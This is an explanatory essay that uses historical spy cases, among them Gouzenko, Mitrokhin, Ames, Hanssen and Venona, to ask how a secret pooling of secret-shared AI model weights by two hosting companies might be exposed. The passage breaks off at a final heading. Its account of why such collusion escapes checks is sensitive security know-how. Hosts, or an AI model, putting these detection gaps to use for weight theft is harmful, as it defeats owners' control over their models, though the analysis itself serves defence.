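# How covert thefts of classified and proprietary secrets came to light, and what this suggests about stolen AI model weights

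## How model weights are split among hosts, and what it means for a theft to be exposed

When a thief copies a weapon design, a cipher key or a chemical formula, the original stays in place, so nothing goes missing to alert the owner. Many such thefts came to light only years later, because someone talked, an outsider read a message, or papers turned up in an unrelated search. Theft of an AI model could be similarly hard to notice. Suppose two companies each hold one part of a model, split so that neither can run it alone, and each has promised to keep its part from the other. They could break that promise by secretly combining the parts. No such case appears to have become public, so the older thefts are the closest available evidence of how one might be discovered.

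### Weights and shares

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make an AI model work. RAND, a US research organisation, includes all the learnable parameters produced by training in the term, and treats the weights as the core of a model's capabilities. A large language model has billions of them. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without paying for the training or being bound by the owner's restrictions on its use.

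One company usually holds all of a model's weights. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the security of hosted language models, describes the common arrangement, in which the provider runs the model and customers reach it only through an interface. In finance, health care and government, the model often runs in an environment that the customer controls or audits. An owner who places weights on other companies' machines has to trust those companies. Secret sharing avoids the need to trust any one of them by splitting data into pieces, called shares, so that enough shares together restore all the data and too few reveal nothing.

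An owner can split a weight of 7 between two hosts using arithmetic modulo 101, which keeps only the remainder after division by 101. The owner draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 60, and gives it to host A. Host B gets 48, which brings the total to 7, because 60 + 48 = 108 and 108 − 101 = 7. If the weight had been 90, the owner could have drawn the same 60 and given host B 30. Every possible weight pairs the 60 with exactly one number for host B, so host A can't infer anything about the weight from the 60 alone. Host B can't infer anything from the 48 either. More computing power wouldn't help, because a single share contains no information about the weight. Anyone with both shares can recover the 7 with one addition.

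Working systems use the same sum with a larger modulus. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) writes it as x = x₀ + x₁ modulo 2ⁿ. Real weights are mostly fractions, so the software first multiplies them by a power of two and rounds the results to whole numbers. With a multiplier of 16, a weight of 0.4375 becomes 7.

A share is different from a slice of the model, because someone who steals one of two shares has only random noise. Large models often run with some layers on one machine and some on another, so each machine holds a readable slice. Someone who steals half the slices has half the model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes protecting slices by changing them over time, so that slices copied at different moments do not fit together.

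Hosts can also compute with their shares without reassembling the weight. To multiply the weight, 7, by 3, host A computes 3 × 60 = 180, which leaves 79 after division by 101, and host B computes 3 × 48 = 144, which leaves 43. The two remainders add up to 122, which leaves 21, or 3 × 7. Multiplying two hidden numbers, such as a weight and a user's input, takes more work because the hosts must exchange messages masked with fresh random numbers.

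In *PUMA*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran a whole language model this way. The model's owner splits the weights among three computing parties. Each weight is the sum of three random numbers, and each party holds two of the three, so any two parties can recover the weights, but one alone cannot. The system took about five minutes to produce one token (a word or part of a word) with a model of seven billion weights, which is small by current standards.

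Progress since then has been modest. Zhou and colleagues compared eight systems of this kind. Two had run a model with seven billion weights or more, none had been evaluated on a production service, and delays were still orders of magnitude longer than in ordinary operation. Ma and colleagues improved on the previous best system of their type by a factor of 1.24 to 1.50, but they treat the weights as public by default and hide only the user's input. Running a leading model on shares is therefore still a research proposal. Storing one in shares is much easier because it needs no computation until the owner wants the weights back. The danger that the holders will combine their shares is the same in both uses.

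### The promise not to combine

Pooling is when parties who promised to keep their shares apart secretly combine them. Every secret-sharing scheme has a threshold t. *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition, in which any t shareholders can restore the secret and any t − 1 learn nothing about it. The secret is mathematically protected against fewer than t holders, but beyond that the scheme relies on the non-collusion assumption, which is that too few holders will cooperate to restore the secret.

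Designers usually spend only a sentence or two defending the assumption that the servers won't collude. *P²RAG* (2026), which describes a two-server search system, defines non-colluding servers as ones that share nothing beyond what the protocol requires. It repeats an older list of reasons from Microsoft: collusion may be physically infeasible, too expensive, illegal, or against the parties' business interests. In *Silent Guardians* (2026), Li and Zhang describe a system in which the owner of a decision-tree model stores it in protected form on two servers. They suggest using independent cloud companies such as AWS and Azure, and consider collusion between them unlikely in practice.

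*MORSE* (2024) argues that a host that hands over its share also gives its competitor evidence of a data leak, which the competitor could use to invoke privacy law against it and take its customers. This works well enough against a one-sided leak, but when two companies swap shares, each holds the same evidence against the other, and neither can report its partner without confessing. The law deters only companies that expect someone to find out. The evidence may also be weak. Dziembowski and colleagues consider an owner who signs every share, so that a signed share in the wrong hands would prove a leak, and they point out that a holder can strip off the signature before passing the share on. The holders can even feed their shares into a joint computation that outputs what they want to know about the secret while neither sees the other's share.

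### Why the system raises no alarm

If enough holders send each other their shares, Dziembowski and colleagues write, "security completely collapses", and the owner cannot tell that it happened unless she can observe a channel between the holders. Pooling copies the shares without changing them, so the next query runs as before. Host A multiplies by 60, host B multiplies by 48, they exchange the usual masked messages, and the user gets the right answer.

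Some schemes check the hosts, but only for wrong answers. In Li and Zhang's design, the user picks a secret number A, and the servers must return each answer v with a second value, A × v. A server that tampers with v cannot produce the matching value because it does not have A. Two servers that copy each other's material but keep answering correctly pass every time, and Li and Zhang leave security against colluding servers to future work. Methods that trace a leaked share to its holder do not cover this kind of collusion either. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026) considers only groups below the threshold, because a larger group can restore and leak the secret "without leaving a meaningful tracing target".

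The owner of copied weights is like a ministry whose clerk has photographed a file and put it back, in that nothing is missing. The owner is worse off in one respect, because the clerk may have left a clue by signing for a file he had no reason to read, whereas each host has every right to open its own share of the weights and does so all day.

Cryptographers have tried to make the illicit restoration of a split secret detectable. In the scheme of Dziembowski and colleagues, any successful illicit restoration leaves at least one participant with proof of it. That participant can take the proof to a judge, such as a blockchain program that holds everyone's deposits and confiscates those of the guilty. To stop the holders from jointly restoring the secret without leaving anyone with proof, the scheme makes restoration require an enormous number of hash computations (a hash is a short fingerprint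 of data). One machine can do these quickly, but the scheme's security depends on the assumption that several machines that distrust each other cannot do them quickly as a joint secret computation.

Collusion comes to light only if a participant chooses to report it. According to an abstract about follow-up work circulated by IACR (2025), the professional association of cryptologists, this approach depends on there being no large coalition of parties who trust one another. The abstract also calls leaks through hidden channels "often impossible to detect". *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) proves that no scheme is unconditionally secure against colluders who can agree in advance to punish whoever talks, even when whistleblowers stay anonymous. The paper's own protocol requires only a small deposit, and it can protect the secret even against colluders who back their pact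 with a deposit roughly t times larger.

Deposits suit the uses Dziembowski and colleagues have in mind, such as sealed bids and embargoed documents, which must stay secret for a limited time. The weights of a leading model may be worth more than any deposit a host would accept, and may stay valuable for far longer. An owner would also have to adopt such a scheme before handing out the shares. Without one, exposure depends on people, messages, papers and use of what was stolen, as it did in older thefts.

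### Four dates and three audiences

A theft is exposed when someone who took no part in it has good evidence that it happened. The date of exposure is easy to confuse with the dates of the theft itself, the first suspicion, the identification of the thief, and publication.

The owner of a model may learn of a theft years before the public does. In an invented case, two hosts pool their shares of the weights in 2027. In 2029 an engineer working for the owner notices that a competitor's product behaves strangely like the owner's model. In 2033 a former employee of one host brings the owner documents that name both companies. The owner settles in private, and a newspaper reports the story in 2041. The delay, meaning the time from the theft to a stated kind of exposure, is six years for the owner and fourteen for the public. The engineer's observation does not count as exposure, because distillation,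 which is training one model on the outputs of another, can make two models alike without any theft of weights.

The dates can also come in a different order, or never come. The public may hear that a secret has leaked before anyone knows who took it, and an owner may identify the thief but never disclose the theft. Published figures often measure the time until the arrest instead. *Treason 101*, a US security training text, gives the example of Robert Lipka, a former National Security Agency employee who was arrested in 1996, 30 years after he left the agency and 22 years after his last contact with Soviet intelligence. Neither figure starts from a theft or shows when anyone first suspected him. Averages of such figures also leave out thefts that are still hidden, including those with the longest delays.

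Who has evidence of a theft matters as much as when they get it. The victim may keep it secret to watch the thief, protect an informant or avoid embarrassment. A rival service, meaning an intelligence agency that is neither the victim's nor the thief's, may also learn of the theft, but it has reason to keep silent because a warning could reveal how it knows. The public generally finds out last. *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II*, a study from PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research centre, counted 117 caught spies named in open sources, but PERSEREC could not say how many more the authorities had caught. A theft that is absent from the public record may therefore be undetected, or the victim may have known about it for a long time.

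### The exposure channels

An exposure channel is the route by which the evidence gets out. *Treason 101* lists four principal ways in which the United States detects spies: sources inside the foreign service, routine counterintelligence monitoring, tips from a friend or spouse, and the spy's own mistakes. It credits sources inside the foreign service, including defectors, with about half the arrests of Americans who held a security clearance. The list is meant for catching spies who are still within reach of arrest. Routine monitoring, for example, relies on watching known foreign intelligence officers, and has no obvious counterpart where two hosts already deal with each other every day. Over several decades more routes open up:

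- A defector leaves the organisation that received the secret and tells what he or she knows.
- A penetration agent stays inside that organisation and secretly reports to its opponent.
- An outsider intercepts the messages of the thief or the receiver, or gets into their computers, and finds the theft described there.
- A colleague, relative or business partner who took part in the theft, or noticed it, reports it.
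- Investigators seize papers or files in a different case and come across the theft in them.
- An archive opens, sometimes after the fall of the government that kept it, and historians find the theft in its records.
- The receiver uses the secret and the owner recognises it, a risk that receivers try to reduce through restrained use, which means limiting or disguising what they do with it.

One case may involve several of these, with a defector supplying the first suspicion, for instance, and an intercepted message the name.

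## Defectors and agents inside the organisation that received the secrets

A thief who hands a secret to an intelligence service has to trust everyone there who learns of it. An officer collects the documents, a clerk enciphers the report about them, an analyst reads it and an archivist files it. Any of these people may later tell the secret's owner, even if they never met the thief.

Investigators can question a defector for years, but only about the past and whatever papers he or she brought out. An agent still working inside the service that received the secrets can look for a missing name when investigators ask. But the service may infer from any arrest that someone inside is talking, so investigators who want to keep the agent alive may have to leave a thief alone, at least for a while.

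### How many arrests this channel explains

*Treason 101* attributes about half of the detections it counts to sources inside the foreign intelligence service, but it covers only Americans with a security clearance who were arrested for espionage. It leaves out foreign thieves, employees who sold trade secrets, and everyone who got away. The text is undated and doesn't list its cases, so readers can't check the count or see how it classifies a spy exposed by several clues.

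Some of these arrests must have come quickly. According to the same text, over a 20-year period the authorities arrested 26% of such spies before they did any damage and another 47% during their first year, leaving 27% who lasted longer. If foreign sources exposed half of all the spies in this group too, they must have exposed at least 23% of the total within a year, even if they also exposed every long-running spy. A source in an embassy can report a new volunteer soon after he walks in. The cases below are mostly slower ones because they show what happens after a theft has succeeded.

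### A cipher clerk in Ottawa

Igor Gouzenko worked as a cipher clerk for Colonel Zabotin, the Soviet military attaché in Canada, who ran a network of informants for Soviet military intelligence, the GRU. Gouzenko had made small mistakes at work, and his superiors wanted to send him home. On the night of 5 September 1945, he left the embassy with more than a hundred documents.

*The Report of the Royal Commission* (Taschereau and Kellock, 1946) describes the office that Gouzenko walked out of. It was behind a double steel door and had barred windows with steel shutters that were closed at night. There was an incinerator in a nearby room. Five cipher clerks served different branches of the Soviet mission, and each used a cipher that the others did not know. Agents were under orders to burn their written instructions after reading them.

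These precautions were effective against outsiders, but Gouzenko worked behind the steel door. The safe in his room held the agents' records and Zabotin's secret diary, and he had enciphered the telegrams himself. The documents mostly used cover names, but in places the writer had crossed out a real name and replaced it with the cover name, and the commission's translators could still read the real one. The two judges then heard some 116 witnesses and studied about 1,000 exhibits, so the case did not rest on Gouzenko's word alone.

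One of the agents was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had joined atomic research at Cambridge in April 1942, according to *The Viennese Connection* (Brown, 2009). He worked on the atomic project in Canada from 1943 to 1945 and was a GRU agent there until Gouzenko identified him, according to the National Archives' catalogue entry for his file from MI5, the British domestic security service. He confessed after British officials confronted him. He had spied in Canada for about two years at most. He was first suspected and identified at the same time, because Gouzenko brought his name with him when he defected. The public heard of the affair early in 1946.

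Gouzenko's job limited what he could reveal. Taschereau and Kellock report his testimony that the NKVD, the Soviet secret police, had its own network in Canada, more extensive and much older than Zabotin's, but its messages went through another clerk's cipher. He also told his questioners of a Soviet spy inside British intelligence with the cover name ELLI. The historical blog Coldspur's *On Philby, Gouzenko, and ELLI* recounts the long argument over ELLI's identity, in which the writer Chapman Pincher devoted much of his later career to trying to prove that ELLI was Roger Hollis, who became head of MI5 in 1956. Gouzenko could only repeat what he had once seen or heard, whereas a penetration agent with access to the right file could have settled the question.

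### An archivist's notes and a secretary in London

Vasili Mitrokhin saw far more in his almost 30 years in the foreign intelligence archive of the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, where he secretly made notes on the files he handled. On 24 March 1992, several years after he retired, he walked into a British embassy in the Baltic states. He had already offered the material to the Americans without success.

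*The Mitrokhin Inquiry Report* (2000), by the Intelligence and Security Committee, a committee of British parliamentarians, describes Mitrokhin's material as ten typed chapters, along with 27 envelopes and 107 exercise books of handwritten notes. The American chapter alone ran to 800 pages, and one envelope contained details of 645 KGB agents and contacts. By the British government's count, the notes led to more than 3,500 reports for 36 countries. MI5 asked Mitrokhin about passages it found unclear. He could explain his own notes, but often he could add nothing, because he had not worked on the cases.

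Jack Straw, then Home Secretary, told Parliament that the notes had no direct value as evidence because they were neither KGB documents nor copies of them. According to his statement in Hansard (1999), the record of parliamentary debates, they were useful for starting or settling investigations. Some of these investigations cleared the person under suspicion.

The best-known name in the notes is Melita Norwood, secretary to the chairman of a metals research association that did secret work for the British atomic project. Her story became public in 1999 as a revelation from Mitrokhin, but MI5 had known for decades. It had doubts about her communist associations in 1945 and revoked her clearance in 1951. In 1965 new information emerged from Venona, the American project to decrypt Soviet messages, which led MI5 to conclude the next year that she had spied in the 1940s. It had no evidence it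 could use in court, and it did not interview her because that would have revealed what it knew while other sensitive investigations were under way. Her spying may have begun before the war. According to *Espionage*, a 1999 article in The Independent, the police almost caught her in 1938 when they broke up a spy ring at Woolwich Arsenal.

Mitrokhin's information about her reached MI5's investigators in June 1992. It confirmed their conclusion and added that she had recruited a civil servant in 1967. MI5 again left her alone, this time to protect Mitrokhin and the leads to spies who were still active in allied countries. By late 1993 the need for secrecy had eased, but officials thought it inappropriate to pursue a very old woman over events nearly 50 years old. The case then "slipped out of sight" until 1998, when it came up in the draft of a book based on Mitrokhin's notes. She confessed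 to a BBC journalist on 10 August 1999, and *The Times* named her on 11 September.

MI5 therefore took about 20 years to learn of the theft, and the public took more than 50. Mitrokhin shortened only the public's delay. Nobody seems to have considered at the time that staying silent could prevent a prosecution. By 1999 the Attorney General took the view that 1992 had been the last opportunity to prosecute, because a court would object that the authorities had known for so long and done nothing.

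### Two KGB officers, one who stayed and one who left

Vladimir Vetrov worked in the part of the KGB that collected Western science and technology. By the usual account, he passed thousands of pages to French intelligence in 1981 and early 1982 while still working there, under the French code name Farewell. The papers covered a programme of thefts, many of them from the 1970s, so the case has no single date of theft. Western officials had suspected such a programme, and they got good evidence of it when France shared Vetrov's material with the United States in 1981. The public learned of it in the mid-1980s, when Vetrov was in prison or dead. A Soviet court had jailed him for a killing, and the Soviet state executed him after the KGB later discovered that he had spied for France.

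Vitaly Yurchenko, a more senior KGB officer, defected to the United States in August 1985. He described two American spies but did not give their real names. One was a former employee of the National Security Agency, the US codebreaking agency, who had approached the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1980. The FBI had recorded his telephone call at the time without knowing who he was. Yurchenko's description helped it find people who recognised the voice as Ronald Pelton's, and it arrested Pelton in November 1985. The description of the other spy fitted Edward Lee Howard, whom the CIA had dismissed in 1983. Howard evaded FBI surveillance in September 1985 and escaped to the Soviet Union. Yurchenko returned to the Soviet Union that November, after about three months of questioning.

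Pelton and Howard had few partners, which was typical of their time. *Decade of the Spy*, a chapter in an official US reader on counterintelligence, counts more than 60 Americans whom the authorities arrested or neutralised for espionage or attempted espionage in the 1980s. Most acted alone and for money. A spy who acts alone has no accomplices who might talk, but staff of the service that buys the secret can still expose the spy.

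### Ames, Hanssen and the wrong suspect

In 1985 and 1986 the CIA and the FBI lost nearly every important agent they had working against the Soviet Union. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) traces many of the losses to two Americans. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, gave the KGB information in June 1985 that exposed Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, KGB officers who secretly worked for the FBI. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, gave the KGB the same two names that October. The KGB arrested both officers, and the Soviet Union executed them. Motorin and Martynov were among the few people who might have heard of a new American spy, so Ames and Hanssen had sold the names of those best placed to expose them.

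Several kinds of evidence led to Ames. After the loss of agents, the CIA and FBI formed a joint team in 1991 to work out who could have betrayed them. In March 1993 the team concluded that the KGB had a spy in the CIA who had started in 1985. It had compelling evidence against Ames by then, but its report only listed him among 40 employees with access to the betrayed operations. According to published accounts, he also had far more money than a CIA salary could explain, and information from Russian sources helped to narrow the search. The FBI arrested him in 1994. His case could be classified under lost agents, money or inside sources, and a tally such as the one in *Treason 101* depends on such choices.

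Hanssen took longer to catch. He first sold secrets to the GRU in November 1979, stopped in 1981, volunteered to the KGB in October 1985 and continued, with a long break in the 1990s, until 2001. He never told the Russians his name, signing himself "Ramon Garcia" and exchanging packages at hidden drop sites. A KGB officer who changed sides could therefore report that a valuable spy existed, and perhaps what he had supplied, but could not identify him.

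After learning in late 1986 that Motorin and Martynov had been arrested, the FBI set up a task force, which could not even establish who in the bureau had seen the two men's files. The task force reported in September 1987 that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI. After Ames's arrest, the bureau searched for a second spy, assumed early on that the spy worked for the CIA, and settled on one CIA officer. An extensive investigation found no conclusive evidence against him, but the FBI still sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that called him a KGB spy and asked whether he could be prosecuted. The bureau had not opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees during this search, although it had information suggesting that the spy might be one of them.

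The Russians had given the FBI a good clue in 1993. Hanssen approached a GRU officer in a garage, said he was an FBI agent who had worked for the KGB as Ramon Garcia, and offered him a package. The officer refused it and told his superiors. Russia took the approach for an American provocation and protested to the US government. The FBI investigated but failed to identify Hanssen, who followed the investigation on the bureau's computer system.

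In late 2000, while prosecutors were still considering the case against the CIA officer, the FBI received information identifying Hanssen as the spy. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General says no more than that publicly about the sources, and reserves its detailed account for a Top Secret version of its report. According to published accounts, the FBI had bought the KGB's file on the spy from a former KGB officer, and the file included a recording of Hanssen's voice and a bag with his fingerprints. Such material could identify him even if nobody at the KGB knew his name. The FBI arrested him on 18 February 2001 and later cleared the CIA officer.

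Investigators who know that a leak exists can still rule out the person responsible. *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies* (Camp, 2019) gives an older example from the British embassy in Turkey. By early 1944 the British suspected a serious leak there, but an inquiry did not identify the source. It was the ambassador's valet, Elyesa Bazna, who had been photographing secret papers for the Germans since October 1943. The ambassador thought him too stupid to be a spy and believed that he spoke no English.

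### What sets the delay

| Spy | Thefts | First suspicion | Identification | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Nunn May | 1943–45, in Canada | September 1945 | September 1945 | 1946 |
| Melita Norwood | 1940s, perhaps earlier | 1965 | 1966 | September 1999 |
| Ronald Pelton | from 1980 | 1980, an unknown caller | autumn 1985 | November 1985 |
| Edward Lee Howard | about 1984 | 1985 | 1985 | 1985 |
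| Aldrich Ames | from 1985 | 1986, an unknown leak | 1993 | 1994 |
| Robert Hanssen | from 1979 | 1986, an unknown leak | late 2000 | February 2001 |

The time from the first theft to identification ranged from about one year to about 21 years. When someone from the other side supplied the decisive evidence, the date of identification depended mainly on events in that person's life. Gouzenko defected because he did not want to go home, and Mitrokhin waited until the Soviet Union had collapsed. Neither acted because of anything Nunn May or Norwood had done, so greater care by the thieves could not have delayed their identification.

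Hanssen seems to have understood this. He broke off contact with the KGB in December 1991 and later said he did so out of guilt. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General doubts that explanation, because the Soviet Union was collapsing then and Hanssen knew of a new search for spies. Both made his exposure more likely.

### What the channel needs

All these cases depended on written records kept by the receiving organisation. Zabotin told his agents to burn their instructions, but he had to report to Moscow, and the copies stayed in his clerk's safe. He even put his worries about secrecy in a telegram. He complained that money for operations reached him through a bank, where it would attract attention once the embassy had no large repairs or purchases to hide it among, and he asked Moscow to mail Canadian dollars instead. A large service can hardly avoid such paperwork, because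 officers move to new posts, their successors need to find the drop sites, and headquarters wants to know what it is paying for.

Someone with access to the records must then have a reason to hand them over. Gouzenko, a clerk, feared returning to the Soviet Union; Mitrokhin, an archivist, wanted to damage the KGB; and the former officer who sold the Hanssen file wanted money, according to published accounts. None of the three had stolen the secrets, so they could reveal the thefts without confessing to them.

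A defector or agent also needs somebody to tell, and this way of discovering thefts has failed most often at that step. Major and Oleson (2017), in *Espionage Against America*, recall that two former Soviet agents, Walter Krivitsky and Whittaker Chambers, provided information about Soviet spies in the US government before the war. An official passed the warning to President Roosevelt in 1939, and Roosevelt dismissed it as absurd. Mitrokhin's information could also have gone unused if he had not tried the British after his offer to the Americans failed.

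Even when an agency takes a defector seriously, the information is less useful if the other side learns of it. In 1945 Elizabeth Bentley, a courier for Soviet intelligence, gave the FBI the names of more than 80 Soviet agents, 27 of them in the US government. The FBI told British intelligence, where Kim Philby, himself a Soviet spy, passed the news to Moscow. The Soviets suspended the whole network. When the FBI began watching the people Bentley had named, it found none of them spying, which Major and Oleson think explains why so few went to prison.

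### A small private group as the recipient

Suppose two companies each hold one share of a model's weights, and ten people across the two companies secretly combine the shares. These ten are both the thieves and the recipients. They have no headquarters to report to and no successors to brief, so they could agree on everything in conversation. They have no cipher clerk or archivist, so everyone who knows about the theft took part in it. Anyone who talks would be confessing to their own part, and would probably have a share of the profits to lose.

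The model's owner is also poorly placed to receive a defector. The CIA and MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, cultivated Soviet officers for every kind of information, including the names of spies. One archivist could open hundreds of cases because one service had run all those agents. A defector from a private group that had committed a single theft could reveal only that theft, and an owner who suspects nothing has no reason to look for a source inside the group. An owner who secretly paid a host's employee for information about the host might also be breaking the law. A government could recruit such a person more easily, but it would first need some interest in the group.

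Other differences make exposure more likely. An engineer can change employers without having to smuggle a family across a border. A group of ten may have nothing like the five separate ciphers that kept information compartmented in Ottawa, so a member who leaves could know the whole story, including the partners' names.

Such a person could also bring better proof than Mitrokhin's handwritten notes. One share alone reveals nothing about the weights, so a few thousand correct weights from a former employee of one host would show that the host had more than its own share. The owner could check them against its original model instead of taking them on trust, though it would still have to rule out a leak from its own copy.

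The figure of about half therefore can't serve as an estimate for a theft of this kind. It describes spies who worked mainly for large state services whose officers another state was trying to recruit. The comparison would be closer if the ten people sold the restored weights to a foreign government. Officials would then have to describe the purchase, pay for it and file the papers, which people who had no part in the theft could read.

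## Intercepted messages and access to the thief's computers

An outsider who can read the receiver's messages can discover a theft without waiting for a clerk or an archivist to change sides. The best-documented case is Venona, the American project that gave MI5 its information about Melita Norwood in 1965. It began as a study of Soviet diplomatic telegrams, not as a search for spies. According to the National Security Agency's short history, *Venona Story* (2019), the US Army had been collecting the enciphered telegrams since 1939 without studying them. Gene Grabeel, who had been a schoolteacher a few weeks earlier, began work on them on 1 February 1943.

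### Why a one-time pad is safe once and weak twice

A Soviet clerk enciphered a telegram in two steps. He looked up each word or phrase in a codebook and wrote down its number. He then added a random number from a pad to each code number, and the receiver used a matching pad to subtract it. The clerk was supposed to use each page of the pad for only one message.

Suppose the code number for "agent" is 61 and the next number on the pad is 93. The clerk adds them to get 154 and sends only the last two digits, 54. An eavesdropper can learn nothing from the 54 alone, because the pad number is random and the 54 could stand for any code number. Host B can learn nothing about a weight from its own share for the same reason.

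If the clerk uses the page a second time, the protection is gone. In this invented example he has sent two three-word messages with the same page:

| | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A in code | 12 (Viktor) | 61 (agent) | 30 (arrived) |
| Message B in code | 12 (Viktor) | 85 (money) | 09 (tomorrow) |
| Pad page, used for both | 58 | 93 | 26 |
| Message A as sent | 70 | 54 | 56 |
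| Message B as sent | 70 | 78 | 35 |
| A minus B | 00 | 76 | 21 |

The eavesdropper has only the two messages as sent. The clerk added the same numbers to both, so subtracting one message from the other removes the pad and leaves the difference between the code numbers. The 00 shows that both messages begin with the same word. If the eavesdropper guesses that the second word of message A is "agent", or 61, then the second word of message B must be 85, since 61 − 85 is −24, which becomes 76 when counting backwards from 100. If the guess is right, the word in the other message will make sense, while a wrong guess usually produces nonsense. One sensible word is weak evidence, but a guess that works for twenty words in a row is almost certainly right.

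An owner of model weights has to follow the same rule. If the owner splits the weights 7 and 90 with the same random 60, keeping only the last two digits as the clerk does, host B gets 47 and 30. Host B can subtract these to learn the difference between the two weights without host A's help.

The real analysts also lacked the codebook. Once they had removed the pad numbers, they had to work out what each code number meant from the contexts in which it appeared. Meredith Gardner, a language teacher who joined the project as the war ended, did much of this work from 1946. In 1945 an American team found a photocopy of a partly burned Soviet codebook in a German signals archive in a Saxon castle, but nobody realised until 1953 that it fitted the messages from 1942 and 1943.

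### Three thousand messages in 37 years

The Soviet manufacturer of the pads had produced some pages twice, about 35,000 by the usual estimate, probably because the German invasion had suddenly increased demand. In autumn 1943 Lieutenant Richard Hallock found this weakness in telegrams about trade. A year later Cecil Phillips and his colleagues broke into another set of messages without knowing that they belonged to the KGB. That is the NSA's name for the service, which had other names at the time.

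By the time the project ended on 1 October 1980, its analysts had translated about 3,000 messages, many of them only in part. They could read 49% of the KGB's 1944 messages from New York to Moscow, 15% of those from 1943 and 1.8% of those from 1942. They could read none from 1939 to 1941, because those used a different cipher that the analysts never broke. A spy's chance of exposure therefore depended heavily on the year the New York office wrote about him. Neither he nor his KGB officer could have known this, because the manufacturer had made the mistake.

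The analysts were always reading messages that were years old. In July 1946 Gardner extracted his first phrase from a KGB message, a telegram sent in August 1944. In December 1946 he read a message the KGB had sent to Moscow two years earlier, listing the leading scientists on the atomic bomb project. In spring 1947 he found that someone on the War Department's General Staff had been passing on highly classified information. The army now had good evidence of thefts, but the thieves appeared in the messages only under cover names.

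### From a cover name to a person

The KGB's New York office told Moscow about its agents' jobs, journeys and families, and investigators searched these messages for details that would fit only one person. According to published accounts, messages from 1944 described a source in Washington who travelled to New York to see his pregnant wife, who was staying with her mother. Many people at the British embassy could have supplied the documents this source passed on, but only the diplomat Donald Maclean had made those journeys. The British identified him in spring 1951.

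A first name in an intercepted message could be too little to identify a spy. By July 1947 the analysts knew that an agent called LIBERAL had a wife named Ethel. But the FBI did not finally identify Julius and Ethel Rosenberg until 1950, after a series of arrested spies had each named the next, leading to Ethel's brother.

Some cover names were careless, such as FROST for the film producer Boris Moros, since the Russian word for frost is *moroz*. Other cover names misled the analysts because the KGB sometimes gave the same name to different people. A footnote to one translation identified BUMBLE-BEE as David Greenglass, an atomic spy and Ethel Rosenberg's brother, but someone later corrected it by hand to Walter Lippmann, a newspaper columnist. The KGB also gave cover names to public figures who had nothing to do with espionage, including President Roosevelt (KAPITAN).

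The historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr count about 349 people in the United States who, according to the messages, had a covert relationship with Soviet intelligence. The count includes contacts whose exact role is unclear, so some may not have stolen anything. Investigators and historians have matched fewer than half of the 349 to real names, which leaves at least 175 known only by a cover name. According to the NSA's history, which gives no total, most of the unidentified names in the New York messages appear three times or fewer, so investigators had too few details to search for.

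The NSA still lists PERS, an important source on the atomic bomb, as unidentified, although notes from a KGB archive have since supplied a name. Venona also did not publicly expose George Koval or Oscar Seborer, two Soviet spies in the bomb project. Koval became known in 2007 and Seborer in 2019, both by other means.

An owner who knows that a theft has happened, but not who did it, can tighten security and work out what the other side has learned. The owner cannot dismiss or charge anyone, however, and the thief may still be at work. Venona went on for so long because the FBI, the CIA and the British asked the NSA to continue, hoping that some of the unidentified names might still lead to people. In the project's last two years, the analysts issued 39 first translations of messages that were by then more than 30 years old.

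### A spy who confessed and a spy who did not

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, fled to Britain in the 1930s and began passing secrets from the British atomic project to the Soviet Union in 1941. He moved to the American project in late 1943. The KGB gave him the code name REST and later CHARLES. By the usual account, one intercepted message summarised a scientific paper by REST on separating uranium, and investigators found that Fuchs had written the paper. Another message described a visit to the agent's sister, who had heard from him by telephone. Fuchs had a sister in Massachusetts. The FBI and the British had identified him by the summer of 1949, around the time of the first Soviet bomb test.

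MI5 now had a name but no evidence it was willing to show in court. Fuchs provided a pretext for questioning him when he told a security officer that his father was moving to East Germany. An MI5 interrogator, William Skardon, talked with him several times without revealing the source of his suspicions. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, pleaded guilty in March and received a sentence of 14 years. The FBI and MI5 had taken about eight years to learn of his spying, and the public learned of it some months later.

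For decades, the public did not know what had led MI5 to Fuchs, and anyone classifying spy cases from newspaper reports would have recorded his as a confession under questioning. Counts such as the one in *Treason 101* may contain similar errors, because a service that reads its opponent's messages has a strong reason to let the public believe another explanation.

Theodore Hall was a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, when he offered information to Soviet intelligence in late 1944. He did not yet have his cover name, MLAD, from the Russian for "young", so the New York office used his real name in a telegram to Moscow. The FBI could read his name in the telegram and questioned him in 1951, but he admitted nothing. The agents could not show him the telegram and found no other evidence that would stand up in court, and prosecutors never charged him.

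Secrecy was only one reason for not using Venona in trials. In an internal memorandum of 1956, the FBI official Alan Belmont warned that a judge might exclude the messages as hearsay, and that defence lawyers could attack the gaps in the text and the reasoning that tied a cover name to their client. A trial would also show the Soviet Union how much the Americans had read. Hall moved to Britain and worked as a biophysicist. The FBI had learned of his spying after about six years, but the public first heard of it after about 50, when the US government released the messages in the mid-1990s.

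### Who knew about Venona, and when

The KGB had limited information about the American work on Soviet ciphers as early as 1944, as Elizabeth Bentley told the FBI the following year. One of its agents, Bill Weisband, a native speaker of Russian, worked in the Russian section of the codebreaking centre from 1945 until 1950. Kim Philby, another Soviet agent, received summaries of the translations as part of his job representing British intelligence in Washington from 1949 to 1951. The CIA got its first official briefing on Venona in 1953. A few books described parts of the project in the 1980s, and the NSA published the first translations in July 1995.

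Moscow acted on what it knew. It changed its ciphers in 1948, and Maclean fled to the Soviet Union in May 1951, shortly before MI5 planned to question him. But as the NSA points out, the Soviets could not get the old messages back. The Americans already had copies, so analysts kept reading the 1944 telegrams for decades after Moscow had found out.

By the time the FBI questioned Hall, the secrecy hid Venona more from the American public and the courts than from the KGB. It may still have been useful, because the KGB probably did not know exactly which messages the analysts had solved.

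### A service inside the thief's network

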